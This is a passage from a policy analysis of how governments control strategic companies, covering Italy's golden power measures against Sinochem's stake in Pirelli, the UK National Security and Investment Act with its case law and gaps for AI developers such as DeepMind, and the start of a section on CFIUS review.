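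The government also used the decree to create what were in effect new trigger events for later intervention. It stated that the risks needed permanent safeguards whatever happened to the pact, and that any later change to Pirelli's corporate governance, including failure to renew the pact, would require notification.

### The compliance inquiry

On 31 October 2024 the prime minister's office opened an inquiry into whether CNRC had broken the conditions, as Pirelli disclosed a week later in *Administrative Procedure Launched for the Possible Breach by CNRC* (2024). The inquiry concerned the ban on "organisational-functional links" between CNRC and Pirelli, according to European Rubber Journal's *Italy probing ‘possible breach’ of Pirelli governance rules by Sinochem* (2024). Bloomberg's *Pirelli’s Top Investor Faces Probe on Possible China-Rule Breach* (2024) reported that investigators wanted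 to know whether Sinochem's directors at Pirelli also had roles inside the Chinese group.

Sinochem denied any breach. The government had 120 days to reach a finding, according to AP's *Italy opens procedure against China’s Sinochem for possible breach of Pirelli governance*, but it took almost 11 months. It found no breach and dismissed the case on 26 September 2025, according to European Rubber Journal's *Italian government clears Chinese shareholder over Pirelli governance probe* (2025).

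The inquiry shows that conditions let a government act between trigger events, since officials could investigate without waiting for a purchase or sale. But they could enforce only what the decree already contained. A ban on "links" is also difficult to apply to a shareholder that may lawfully nominate directors, because those directors will know and talk to the people who chose them. The limit on board seats that the government imposed in 2026 is much easier to check.

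### American rules and the end of the pact

By then, US rules on connected vehicles had become a problem for Pirelli. The rules restrict technology with links to China, and QuiFinanza's *Golden Power su Pirelli, il socio cinese minaccia azioni legali* describes them as banning software and hardware from companies with significant Chinese shareholders. A tyre that sends data to the car could fall under that ban even if an Italian company makes it. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Pirelli, the market points to a change in governance* (2026) reported that carmakers were already choosing suppliers for their 2027 models, which would need authorisation before entering the US market.

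The conditions of 2023 did not solve this problem. They limited what Sinochem could do with its shares, but it still owned more than a third of the company. Over the following months the two sides discussed several solutions:

- Sinochem offered to freeze its voting rights for three years by placing them in a trust. QuiFinanza reports that soundings with the US administration went badly.
- Sinochem then proposed moving the sensor business into a separate company that Pirelli would own outright. Camfin objected that this would destroy value.
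- Camfin wanted Sinochem to cut its stake from 34% to 10%. The talks reportedly stalled because Sinochem wanted a price that reflected control of the company.

On 23 January 2026 Camfin announced that it would not renew the pact expiring on 18 May. Three days later, Bloomberg's *Pirelli Split Widens With China Plan to Ringfence US Refused* (2026) reported that Camfin had also rejected a Chinese plan to ring-fence the US business.

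On 5 February, Pirelli's board voted against separating Cyber Tyre. Casaluci had argued that a split would cut the sensor business off from important patents and weaken its development. The company also said a split would not satisfy American law, according to Rubber World (2026). Bloomberg's *Pirelli’s Board Rejects Cyber Tyre Unit Spin-Off Plan* (2026) reported that a majority of directors backed Casaluci and Sinochem's appointees voted against him. Sinochem's side had eight of the 15 directors, enough to win the vote, so at least one of the eight must have supported management or not voted.

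Ending the pact gave the government a second trigger for its golden power. Camfin notified the government on 30 January and CNRC did so on 3 February. Business Day's *Italy tightens grip on Pirelli with curbs on Sinochem stake* (2026) reported that Pirelli and Camfin then asked for restrictions on Sinochem, arguing that its stake complicated their plans in the United States. The options under discussion in March included a blind trust and limits on Sinochem's voting rights, according to Teleborsa's *Pirelli, entro il 15 aprile la decisione del governo sulla golden power* (2026).

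### The 2026 decree

The cabinet's decree of 10 April 2026 let Sinochem keep its votes but limited the candidates it could put forward and the jobs they could hold. Pirelli's *New Measures to Marco Polo/CNRC by Golden Power PMO Decree* (2026) sets out the conditions in detail.

| | June 2023 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Renewal of the pact | Decision not to renew it |
| Chief executive | Camfin chooses | No director from Sinochem's list may hold the post |
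| Board | Camfin names 4 of the 12 directors on the joint list | Sinochem may propose 3 candidates, 2 of them independent |
| Information barrier | Protected technology and Cyber Tyre data | Extended to other non-public technical information and research |
| Annual report to the ministry | From the audit committee | From the whole board |
| Share sales | No condition announced | Sinochem must report sales and may not sell to companies under SASAC |
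| Duration | No fixed end | While the stake is above 9.99% |

Pirelli's articles allow at most 15 directors, according to its governance report, Pirelli (2026). Il Giornale's *Pirelli, cinesi in guerra contro il Golden Power* gives Sinochem three seats out of 18, so its total must be wrong. Shareholders later elected 15 directors.

The ban on top offices covers the chairman, vice chairman and chief executive. Sinochem's directors may not chair a board committee either, and no committee may have more than one of them. Even if Sinochem's list won the most votes at a shareholders' meeting, it would get only three seats.

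One condition comes close to the appointment rights that some golden shares carry. Pirelli must give sole responsibility for its security unit to a director who holds only Italian citizenship and has a security clearance. The government doesn't choose this director, but it must agree that the candidate is suitable.

The government needed a new decree partly because the old one relied on the pact. Camfin's right to four places on a joint list had little effect without one. Quartz, citing the Financial Times, had described Camfin's right to appoint the chief executive as indefinite, but that right is not among the conditions that Pirelli listed in 2026. The government tied the new conditions to the size of Sinochem's stake, which does not depend on any agreement between the owners. Sinochem can ask for a review if the circumstances behind the conditions change.

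The government cited national security. It described Pirelli as the first company in the world to invest in turning a tyre into a sensor, and said the technology was advanced enough to help monitor critical infrastructure and support self-driving cars. It considered the conditions a proportionate way to protect these assets after the pact ended. *Italy limits Sinochem's Pirelli board seats* (Vimal, 2026) reports that people who spoke to Bloomberg gave a more commercial reason, protecting Pirelli's access to the American market. The two aims are compatible, but a court would probably accept security as a justification more readily than help for an exporter.

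### Sinochem's challenge

Marco Polo called the measures "discriminatory" and said they harmed its legitimate rights under Italian company law and Pirelli's articles. On 7 June 2026, Marco Polo and CNRC served two identical appeals asking the Lazio regional court to annul the decree, according to Teleborsa's *Pirelli, i soci cinesi ricorrono al Tar contro il Golden Power* (2026). Pirelli reserved the right to join the case to defend its interests. No ruling was known as of late November 2026.

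The complaint has some merit. Sinochem bought its shares before golden power covered this technology, and the government later removed much of the influence that such a stake normally carries. Camfin, a smaller shareholder in Pirelli, had asked for the restrictions and benefited from them. Italian law also deliberately treats investors in advanced technology differently if they come from outside the European Economic Area.

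The government can answer that the difference in treatment reflects a difference in risk, because the Chinese state controls Sinochem and could ask it for the data. The condition barring companies under SASAC from Cyber Tyre data addresses that risk directly, but the one stopping Sinochem's directors from chairing a remuneration committee has much less to do with it.

Judging by the other recent golden power cases, Sinochem has little to gain from disputing the threat to Cyber Tyre. It might do better to argue, as Cedacri successfully did, that there was no trigger event. The government's 2023 decree required notification if the pact was not renewed, but a decree may not be able to extend the powers the statute gives. But ending the pact did change who could control Pirelli, and CNRC had itself notified the change. Sinochem probably has a weaker case than UniCredit had against the length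 of the conditions, because Sinochem can end its conditions by selling shares.

### The vote of 25 June

Shareholders elected the new board on 25 June 2026. Camfin's list won 12 seats with about 58.07% of the capital represented at the meeting, and Marco Polo's list won three with 41.9%, according to Pirelli (2026). Two of Sinochem's three directors were independent, as the decree required. At its first meeting the board made Tronchetti Provera chairman and unanimously confirmed Casaluci as chief executive, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. It also elected Giovanni Tronchetti Provera vice chairman, with Sinochem's directors voting against.

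The number of Chinese-nominated directors fell from eight to three, but Sinochem would probably have lost the vote even without the decree. Shareholders with 81.44% of the capital took part, so Sinochem's 34.1% stake made up 41.9% of the capital represented. Its list received that same share of the vote, so almost nobody else voted for it. Camfin held 26.2%, according to Euronext, and needed other investors' votes to win. It had put three candidates from professional investors on its list, which probably helped.

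Sinochem was already isolated a year earlier. At the annual meeting in June 2025, it was the only shareholder to vote against the accounts, which passed with about 57% of the capital represented (Pirelli, *Shareholders Meeting Held*, 2025). The joint list had given Sinochem more directors than it could win alone. Once Camfin ended the pact, Sinochem was likely to get the three seats that went to the losing list.

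The decree still protected Camfin against low turnout. If holders of less than about 68% of the shares had voted, Sinochem would have had a majority of the votes, but the decree would have limited it to three seats. The decree may also have discouraged other investors from supporting a shareholder that the government was trying to restrain, although Sinochem's isolation in 2025 suggests that few would have supported it anyway.

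### The share sales

In late July 2026 Sinochem sold 14% of Pirelli to Lumina Crown, an investment company owned by the Czech businessman Michal Strnad. He paid €6.50 a share, about €987 million in total, according to Teleborsa's *Pirelli, il ceco Michal Strnad acquista il 14% da Sinochem* (2026). Strnad also owns the Czechoslovak Group, a large defence manufacturer. Lumina Crown, which is Czech and so inside the EU, said the purchase needed no golden power clearance.

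The sale left Sinochem with 20.1% of Pirelli. Calcio e Finanza pointed out that this was not enough to lift the restrictions, which apply to any stake above 9.99%.

Sinochem sold another 70 million shares in November, again at €6.50, which was about 4% below the latest market price, according to Il Messaggero's *Pirelli, Sinochem riduce ancora la sua quota*. Journal du Pneu's *Pirelli : Sinochem toujours plus proche de la sortie* (2026), using data from Italy's market regulator, puts the remaining stake at 13.67%. Sinochem was by then the third-largest shareholder, behind Strnad and the companies of Tronchetti Provera, which together held 29.9%.

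Selling about 40 million more shares would take Sinochem below the 10% threshold. Analysts at the bank Equita expect it to sell its whole remaining stake, but Sinochem has not confirmed this. An analyst at Mediobanca suggested that a stake below 10% could loosen the limits on Sinochem's governance rights and let another investor buy more, according to Teleborsa's *Pirelli, Sinochem scende sotto il 14%* (2026). That would be an odd incentive, because the government would relax its conditions just as Sinochem became too small a shareholder to make much use of the freedom.

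### Why did Sinochem sell?

The government did not order Sinochem to sell, but QuiFinanza read the 9.99% threshold as a clear signal that ministers wanted a sale. The timing somewhat supports this view. Before the decree, talks about cutting the stake to 10% had failed because Sinochem wanted a premium. Within four months of the decree, Sinochem had sold 14%, and in November it accepted a discount.

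The earlier conditions seem to have had a weaker effect. Sinochem lost the right to choose the chief executive, but that was evidently not enough to make it leave. QuiFinanza says the total Chinese holding fell from 46% to 34% after 2023, so there may have been some early selling. But Sinochem still had 37% in November 2024, according to AP, and it does not appear to have sold any shares between then and July 2026. Its stake fell to 34.1% only because bondholders exchanged their bonds for new Pirelli shares in December 2025.

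By summer 2026 Sinochem had good reasons to sell even without a decree. The pact had ended, and Sinochem had lost the vote for the board, so it could no longer run Pirelli. The American rules threatened the value of its investment, and its presence as a shareholder might cost Pirelli sales. It also had a potential buyer in Strnad, who was willing to take a large block of shares.

The most likely explanation is that the American rules made Sinochem's stake a problem for the whole company, while golden power made the stake less useful to Sinochem, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. The Italian government also worked alongside a shareholder who wanted the same outcome and had the votes to take over the board. A state that tried to push out the founders of an AI developer, with no friendly shareholder to replace them, would probably find it much harder.

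### What could a golden share have done?

If the Italian government had held a golden share in Pirelli since 2015, with the usual British cap of 15% on shareholdings, it could have kept ChemChina from taking control. There would have been no pact to review, and probably no Chinese stake large enough to cause trouble in the United States. But the Court of Justice had ruled against such a cap at BAA, so Italy would have needed a convincing security reason for limiting investment in a tyre company.

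A narrower golden share could have required the state's consent to the choice of chief executive or the transfer of important technology. Ministers could have opposed Bruno's appointment as soon as the owners agreed on it in May 2022, instead of waiting ten months for the review to begin. The veto would have survived the end of the pact, and nobody could have questioned whether a trigger event had occurred. With a right to appoint a director, the government might also have learned, without opening an inquiry, what Sinochem's directors were doing.

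However, a veto over the chief executive's appointment would only have let ministers reject candidates until the owners proposed someone acceptable. They could not have installed Casaluci themselves. An ordinary golden share also would not have required Pirelli to create a security unit or forbidden CNRC to give Pirelli instructions. The 2023 decree did both, because golden power let the government impose duties on the company and its shareholder.

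The drafters would also have had to foresee in 2015 that a tyre might become a source of sensitive data, which Italy's own screening law did not yet recognise. A general veto over "strategic technology" might have covered Cyber Tyre, but the Court of Justice had objected to such vague wording in earlier golden shares. By 2023 officials could name the technology and the companies they wanted to keep away from it.

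A golden share would not have solved Pirelli's problem with the American rules unless it capped shareholdings. Washington was concerned that a Chinese state company owned a large part of Pirelli, and an Italian veto over Pirelli's decisions would not have reduced that stake.

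## What can the UK government control under the National Security and Investment Act 2021?

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the UK government examine deals that give someone control over a company or asset connected with the UK. If the government finds a risk to national security, it can block the deal, reverse it or impose conditions. Unlike Italy's golden power, the Act does not cover a company's own resolutions, so the government can intervene only when a deal gives someone control.

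Before the Act came into force in January 2022, ministers had to rely on merger law. According to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021), they could usually intervene only if the target had a UK turnover above £70 million, or if the merger created or increased a 25% share of supply in some market. In 2018 the government cut the turnover figure to £1 million for a few sensitive sectors, and in July 2020 it added AI to those sectors. The Act has no minimum turnover, which matters for AI because a research company can be strategically important long before it sells much.

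The Act does not define "national security", an omission that Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021* calls unhelpful. Ministers must publish a statement of how they expect to use their powers, and they consider what the target does, who the buyer is and how much control the buyer gains. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, infers three main concerns from past decisions: disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to British defence and intelligence capabilities, and the transfer of technology to a potential adversary. Investors still have to guess how ministers will apply these concerns to a new technology. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Italy's golden shares partly because of similar uncertainty, but EU rules on the movement of capital no longer bind the UK.

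The Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. A London pension fund that buys 30% of an AI developer is subject to the same law as a Chinese state company, although ministers are likely to see the risks very differently.

### Which deals are trigger events?

The government's guidance, *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*, describes four kinds of trigger event. In 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, the buyer must notify the government of some of these events and get approval before completing the deal.

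| Trigger event | Example at an AI developer | Must the buyer notify in a sensitive area? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or votes rise above 25%, rise above 50%, or reach 75% | An investor with 20% buys another 10% | Yes |
| The buyer gains enough votes to pass or block resolutions | An investor buys a special class of share that outvotes the others | Yes |
| The buyer gains material influence over the company's policy | An investor with 20% becomes the largest shareholder and advises on strategy | No |
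| The buyer gains the use or control of an asset | Another company takes a licence to use the model weights | No |

The thresholds are far apart. In the guidance's example, the government can review an investor's increase from 20% to 30%, but usually not the same investor's later increase from 30% to 40%. The next opportunity comes when the holding passes 50%. So if ministers want to impose conditions on a large minority shareholder, they need to do so when the shareholder passes 25%.

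An investor with less than 25% can still trigger the Act by gaining material influence, which means being able to affect how the company runs its business, for instance through a right to appoint directors. Officials judge this case by case, using the approach of the Competition and Markets Authority, which reviews mergers. But once an investor has material influence, gaining more of it is not a new trigger event.

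According to the guidance on the Act, a minority shareholder's veto rights count as voting rights only if they cover all or nearly all of the company's affairs. A foreign investor with 10% of an AI developer and a veto over named decisions would therefore not have to notify the government, even though those vetoes could work much like a golden share. Officials could still call in the deal if they found out about it and thought the vetoes gave material influence.

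The rules on assets may be the most important for AI. Qualifying assets include ideas, information and techniques with economic value, which should cover model weights and training methods. The rules can apply even if the buyer gains only a contractual right to use the asset. An asset outside the UK also qualifies if someone uses it in connection with activities in the UK or to supply goods or services to people there.

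Foreign companies qualify on similar terms if they operate in the UK or supply goods or services to people there. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT to British users, so a purchase of 30% of OpenAI would formally be a trigger event, even if the buyer and seller were both American. The 5% stake for the US government that Chivers reported would fall below the thresholds, but it would still be a trigger event if it came with material influence.

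### The new definition of AI

The current mandatory notification rules, which date from 2021, cover companies that research AI, or develop products using it, for any of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. These categories do not suit frontier AI developers well, because their models are general-purpose. Most such developers do some cyber security work and would probably be covered for that reason, but the definition does not depend on how capable their models are.

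In July 2025 the government proposed to stop covering businesses that only use off-the-shelf AI, and to cover the development of systems that create or improve AI capabilities. Some of the 25 respondents on AI thought the proposal was still too broad and suggested a threshold based on computing power, or an exemption for minor technical changes. Others wanted the rules on testing AI to focus on sensitive work, such as safety and security tests of frontier models.

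The government replied on 12 March 2026 in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). It will limit the main part of the definition to companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. It will exclude the use of licensed third-party AI, routine business use of AI that is not sold to consumers, and certain modifications and tests that companies carry out when deploying a system. The planned changes do not include a computing-power threshold.

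A company that trains its own large models would clearly fall under the new definition. Companies that adapt somebody else's model will be harder to classify. Officials would want to know about a start-up that retrains an openly available model for military planning, but not about a retailer that adjusts the same model to answer customers' questions, so the final wording has to distinguish between them.

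Other changes would affect an AI developer's suppliers. The government proposed to cover all data centres run by third parties, and it is creating a separate category for semiconductors that includes the design of processors and memory chips. Macfarlanes' *What's Caught And What's Not?* (2026) counts 19 sensitive areas under the new rules. The Cabinet Office's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* explains that the current rules apply until new secondary legislation comes into force, and RUSI still described that legislation as pending in late September 2026.

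### From call-in to final order

Once officials accept a notification, they have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in, which means opening a full national security assessment. A minister can call in a deal if they reasonably suspect it creates a risk. The assessment takes up to 30 working days. The minister can extend it by 45 working days, and the parties can agree to a further extension. The clock stops while officials wait for information they have formally demanded.

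The government can also call in a deal it wasn't notified about. It must do so within six months of learning of the deal and within five years of the deal itself. The five-year limit doesn't apply if the buyer was required to notify the government and didn't.

Ministers can normally call in each trigger event only once. If they clear an investor who buys 30% of an AI developer, they cannot reopen the case two years later, even if the developer's models have become more dangerous. The main exception is when someone gave the government false or misleading information.

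During the assessment, the minister can make an interim order to stop the parties from doing anything that would make the final decision harder to carry out. If the target is an AI developer, the obvious use would be to stop the buyer's staff from accessing the model weights.

To make a final order, the minister must conclude that, on the balance of probabilities, the trigger event has created or would create a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. The order can require people to do or refrain from doing things, and can appoint someone to supervise or even conduct a company's activities. The government can also give financial assistance to a company because of an order.

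White & Case's *UK FDI* lists typical conditions, including security rules for information, buildings and staff, and a duty to tell the government before taking certain actions. Orders can also require a company to keep operating. In 2025, according to RUSI, the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience had to keep manufacturing and supplying from the UK. Such a condition comes closer to compelling action than a golden share normally can, but it would not keep a failing company solvent.

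The conditions in a final order can last indefinitely. The minister must keep them under review and can vary or revoke them, and a company can ask for this if circumstances change. A golden share also gives a state lasting influence, but the power to vary a final order is more flexible than a list of vetoes in a company's articles. That power is still limited to the risk from the original deal, so a minister could hardly use an old order about foreign access to a laboratory to control an AI developer's product releases.

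The government does not have to publish anything about a deal until it makes a final order (*Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, 2022). It must then publish a notice, but the reasons given are often only a few lines long.

#### Penalties

If a buyer completes a notifiable deal without approval, the deal is void. The buyer can be fined up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison for up to five years. The same maximum penalties apply to breaking an interim or final order, with additional daily fines while the breach continues. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

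The government has been lenient about late filings. In the year to March 2026 it found 42 potential offences of completing a deal without approval and fined nobody, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Instead, the companies had to assure officials that they had taken steps to prevent further breaches. This may be sensible with firms that misunderstood a technical definition, but at an AI developer the fine is an important part of the deterrent, because voiding a sale would not recover copied weights.

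### How often does the government use the Act?

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026. Mondaq's *More Screenings, But Fewer Interventions* compares the year's results with those of the previous three years. The last column of the table uses RUSI's figures for deals the government prohibited, which include the forced sales of 2022.

| Year to March | Filings reviewed | Deals called in | Abandoned after call-in | Final orders | Deals prohibited |
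|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 766 | 65 | 11 | 15 | 5 |
| 2024 | 847 | 41 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1,079 | 56 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| 2026 | 1,220 | 60 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The government called in only 4.4% of the notifications it reviewed in the latest year. The number of deals it has needed to look at closely has stayed fairly steady while filings have grown by more than half, so many of the extra filings were probably harmless. As in Italy, the figures leave out buyers who gave up before filing.

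Deals that nobody notified seem to be a more serious problem than their number suggests. They made up six of the 60 call-ins. But only five of the nine final orders came from notified deals, according to Clifford Chance. If the government had waited for companies to notify it, it would have missed some of the cases it considered most risky.

Buyers linked to the UK accounted for five of the nine final orders and 52% of call-ins, which partly supports the suggestion by Mills & Reeve, another law firm, that officials care less about a buyer's nationality than about what the buyer would control. But nationality clearly still affects the government's assessment of risk, even though the law treats every buyer alike. *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK-linked buyers made 72% of the accepted notifications, while buyers linked to China made 2%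 of them and accounted for 30% of the call-ins. A deal can have several buyers of different origins, so some of the "UK" cases may also involve foreign investors.

The median time from notification to final order was 122 working days, or nearly six months, including periods when the review clock was paused. An AI developer could release a new model in that time. The delay matters more if the buyer already owns the company than if it is waiting for approval.

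### Newport Wafer Fab

Newport Wafer Fab, in south Wales, was the UK's largest semiconductor plant. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, already held 14% of it and bought the other 86% in July 2021. The Act had received royal assent but was not yet in force. Because it applies to deals completed on or after 12 November 2020, ministers could still call in the purchase, which they did in May 2022.

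In November 2022 the government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab. It was concerned that the plant might return to making compound semiconductors, which have military uses, and that Nexperia could use that technology in ways that undermined British capabilities. It was also concerned that the site could give Nexperia access to expertise in the surrounding cluster of semiconductor firms, and that Nexperia's presence might keep those firms out of future work on national security.

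The order shows that ministers can act on possible future risks, in this case what the plant might later make and what its owner might learn from nearby organisations. A minister could use similar reasoning about an AI laboratory whose present models are harmless but whose researchers could build something dangerous. The order was also limited to the acquisition that triggered it. Nexperia had to sell the shares it had bought in 2021, but under the order's terms it could have kept its earlier 14%.

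Nexperia began a court challenge but later agreed to sell the plant to the American company Vishay, which completed the purchase in March 2024. By then, Nexperia had owned the whole plant for 32 months.

The government reviewed Newport late partly because the law had changed, but the Act itself also allows long delays. In November 2024 the government ordered the owner of FTDI, a Glasgow chip designer, to sell an 80.2% stake it had bought almost three years earlier.

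### The University of Manchester licence

The first deal the government blocked under the Act was a technology licence, not the purchase of a company. The University of Manchester had planned to license two vision sensor designs, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The sensors process images on the chip that captures them, so a camera can react without sending every picture to a separate computer. The licence would have let the Chinese company develop, make and sell products using the technology.

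In July 2022 the government prohibited the deal because the technology could help build defence or other capabilities that might threaten national security. The university kept its designs, and the government did not require anyone to sell anything.

The Manchester order is probably the closest precedent for model weights, because it shows that ministers can stop a contract that transfers only the right to use a technology. Someone who wants an AI developer's technology may not need its shares. The one deal the government blocked in 2025–26 also concerned assets, which a Chinese-backed joint venture wanted to acquire from the British graphene company Versarien.

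The government benefited in the Manchester case from making its order before the transfer. But the Act doesn't require anyone to notify the government of an asset deal, even in a sensitive area. A developer could license its weights abroad without telling the government, and if officials discovered the contract a year later, they could cancel it but that wouldn't recover the copies. The Act also doesn't cover theft, because a thief doesn't acquire a right that ministers can review.

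### LetterOne's court challenge over Upp

Upp was a start-up building a fibre broadband network in eastern England. A British company owned by LetterOne, a Luxembourg investment group, bought it in January 2021. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the UK sanctioned two of LetterOne's founders, the Russian businessmen Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven. In December 2022 the government ordered LetterOne's company to sell all of Upp, which had to complete a security audit of its network before the sale.

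The published notice gave only two reasons, the buyer's ultimate owners and Upp's growing network. Neither would necessarily have alarmed officials in January 2021, when the network was small and the buyer's founders were not under sanctions. The five-year window therefore lets the government take account of later events if it has not already reviewed the deal. It also exposes investors to changes in international politics.

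LetterOne challenged the order in the High Court, arguing that a forced sale was disproportionate because lesser measures could have dealt with the risk, and that the process had been unfair. The court rejected the challenge in November 2024, in the first judgment on a final order. It gave ministers considerable freedom to assess the risk and choose the remedy, because they have access to expertise and intelligence that judges lack.

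The case went to judicial review, in which a court checks whether a decision was lawful but does not remake it. A claimant normally has only 28 days to bring a case under the Act, compared with up to three months for most judicial reviews. Courts can also hear sensitive evidence in closed session, without showing it to the claimant. A company has a fuller right of appeal against a fine, but not against the finding that it poses a threat.

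The court was reluctant to question the government's view of the threat, as Italian judges were in the TIM and Manta cases. UniCredit had more success by challenging how long particular conditions would last, but that argument is little help against an order to sell everything.

LetterOne's challenge was also decided too late to save its investment. Virgin Media O2 had bought Upp in September 2023, more than a year before the judgment. A ruling like this can still make ministers more careful about future orders, but that is a weak safeguard for the owners of a fast-moving AI business.

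### Why does the Act give no hold over Google DeepMind?

The Act gives the government almost no control over Google DeepMind, the most important AI developer based in the UK. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and both now belong to Alphabet. The Act exempts acquisitions completed before 12 November 2020, so ministers cannot call in the purchase for review, however much DeepMind's technology has advanced since.

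They probably could not have intervened under the old law either. DeepMind was a small research company in 2014, with sales far below £70 million, and its purchase seems unlikely to have met the 25% share-of-supply test.

The exemption leaves DeepMind's ordinary decisions outside the Act. Its managers can train a larger model, release it, cancel a safety project or move researchers to California without asking the government, because none of these decisions by itself gives anyone new control over a company or asset. A British golden share could have required the government's consent for some of them, but the government never had one in DeepMind.

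A new trigger event could give ministers a way in:

- If Alphabet sold more than 25% of DeepMind, the buyer would almost certainly have to notify the government.
- If someone bought a majority of Alphabet's votes, they would also gain indirect control of DeepMind, because the Act follows an unbroken chain of majority stakes. A 30% stake in Alphabet would not have this effect on its own.
- If DeepMind licensed its model weights to another company, ministers could call in the licence as an acquisition of an asset.
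- If Alphabet moved DeepMind's shares from one subsidiary to another, the transfer could be a trigger event even though Alphabet remained the ultimate owner.

Even then, the government could use a final order only to address a risk that the trigger event creates. Officials might justify strict security conditions if a foreign investor bought 30% of DeepMind, but a transfer between two Alphabet subsidiaries would rarely create a new risk. According to the guidance, most internal reorganisations are likely to be harmless.

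If Google were buying DeepMind today, it would have to notify the government and wait for approval, and ministers could ask for lasting conditions on security or on keeping research in the UK. They might also seek control outside the Act, as they did when they took a golden share in Royal Mail. But they would not have to impose anything, and most American buyers get clearance. Buyers linked to the United States accounted for 28% of accepted notifications in 2025–26 and two of the nine final orders, according to Mitchell and colleagues.

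The planned reforms would make DeepMind's position slightly more secure. The government intends to exempt internal reorganisations from mandatory notification (Cabinet Office, *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth*, 2026). This would remove much unnecessary paperwork, but also the filing that Alphabet is most likely to have to make about DeepMind.

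## What can CFIUS impose, and where does its power stop?

CFIUS can attach conditions to a foreign investment in an American business, and the president can block the investment or make the investor sell. Some of these conditions reach as far into a company as a golden share would. But the committee has no power until a foreign person invests, so an American-owned AI developer can choose its research, staff and products without the committee's approval.

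### The law and the committee

President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975. Its current powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress added in 1988 and which is now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, "War and National Defense." Congress amended the law in 2007 to establish the committee by statute, and again in 2018 to extend its authority to some investments that don't give the investor control and to land near ports and military sites.

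The Treasury chairs CFIUS. The other members are the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and two White House offices, one for trade and one for science and technology. The Director of National Intelligence assesses the threat from each deal but has no vote.

### Which deals are covered?

A foreign person is a foreign national, government or entity, or any company that one of them controls. A company formed under foreign law is a foreign entity if its main place of business is abroad or its shares trade mainly on foreign exchanges. CustomsMobile's *§ 800.220* gives an exception for companies in which US nationals ultimately own most of the equity. Such a company can still be a foreign person if a foreign national controls it, as in an example in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.224 Foreign person*.

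eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the holder uses it, and sets no minimum shareholding. It lists "a special share" among the means of control, so a foreign government with a golden share in an American company could count as controlling it. The important matters include selling the main assets, closing or moving research facilities, choosing new lines of business, and appointing staff with access to sensitive technology. A government drafting a golden share for an AI developer could use much of the same list.

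The regulation's examples show how much more the investor's rights matter than the size of the stake:

| Foreign investor's stake | Rights that come with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | Appoints one of seven directors; standard minority protections | No |
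| 20% | Has agreed to stay passive; two standard minority protections | No |

The standard protections include vetoes over selling all the company's assets and over contracts with the majority owner. The American test is stricter here than the British one, because under the UK Act an investor with a 10% stake and a veto over named decisions does not have to notify anyone.

Since 2020 CFIUS has also been able to review smaller investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. According to FindLaw, such an investment is covered if it gives the foreign investor access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or involvement in substantive decisions. The 13% investor in the table would therefore face review after all if the company made critical technology.

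CFIUS can review a foreign takeover of any American business. If the investor would not gain control, CFIUS's power to review the deal depends on the kind of business. An AI developer might qualify because of the personal data it holds, or because it counts as a critical technology business. Critical technology status depends on export-control lists, which may not be updated to cover the developer's models.

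Foreign investors can put in a good deal of money without CFIUS review. In an example from CustomsMobile, an investor already has a 4% stake that CFIUS cleared and buys another 5% without gaining new rights. CFIUS's jurisdiction does not cover the second purchase. In an example from eCFR, a foreign partner invests in a fund but gets no technical information and no say in the companies the fund buys, and that investment is not covered either.

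An existing investor that gains new rights can trigger a review without buying more shares. This is one of four types of transaction that the 2018 amendment added, according to the Treasury's summary on govinfo. Asset purchases are covered less fully. CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301* includes some deals that give a foreign person control of assets, but the assets generally have to amount to a business. A licence of model weights alone would more likely be a matter for export controls, whereas British ministers could call it in for review, as they did with the Manchester sensor licence.

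### From filing to presidential order

Most filings are voluntary. The main exceptions, set out in eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, are certain investments in critical technology and cases where a foreign state has a substantial interest in an investor that is acquiring a substantial interest in a sensitive business. Companies often file anyway because clearance normally protects a deal from later review. CFIUS can call in an uncleared deal at any time, while the British government usually has five years at most, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026).

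A case can go through five steps:

1. The parties file a short declaration or a full notice. On a declaration, the committee has 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a notice, open a review itself or say that it cannot reach a conclusion.
2. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days. Officials weigh the threat from the investor, the weaknesses of the business and the consequences if the investor exploited them.
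3. If a risk remains, the committee investigates for up to another 45 days. It must normally also investigate when a foreign government would gain control. In extraordinary circumstances it can add 15 days.
4. If conditions would deal with the risk, the committee negotiates them with the parties, usually in a national security agreement. It can also impose them.
5. If conditions would not be enough, the parties can abandon the deal. Otherwise the committee can refer it to the president, who has 15 days to announce a decision.

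That comes to at most 120 days for a notice, but parties who need longer withdraw their notice and refile it, which restarts the clock. Deadlines also stop running when Congress lets government funding lapse, and CFIUS complained that such lapses had held up active cases for more than 120 days in total.

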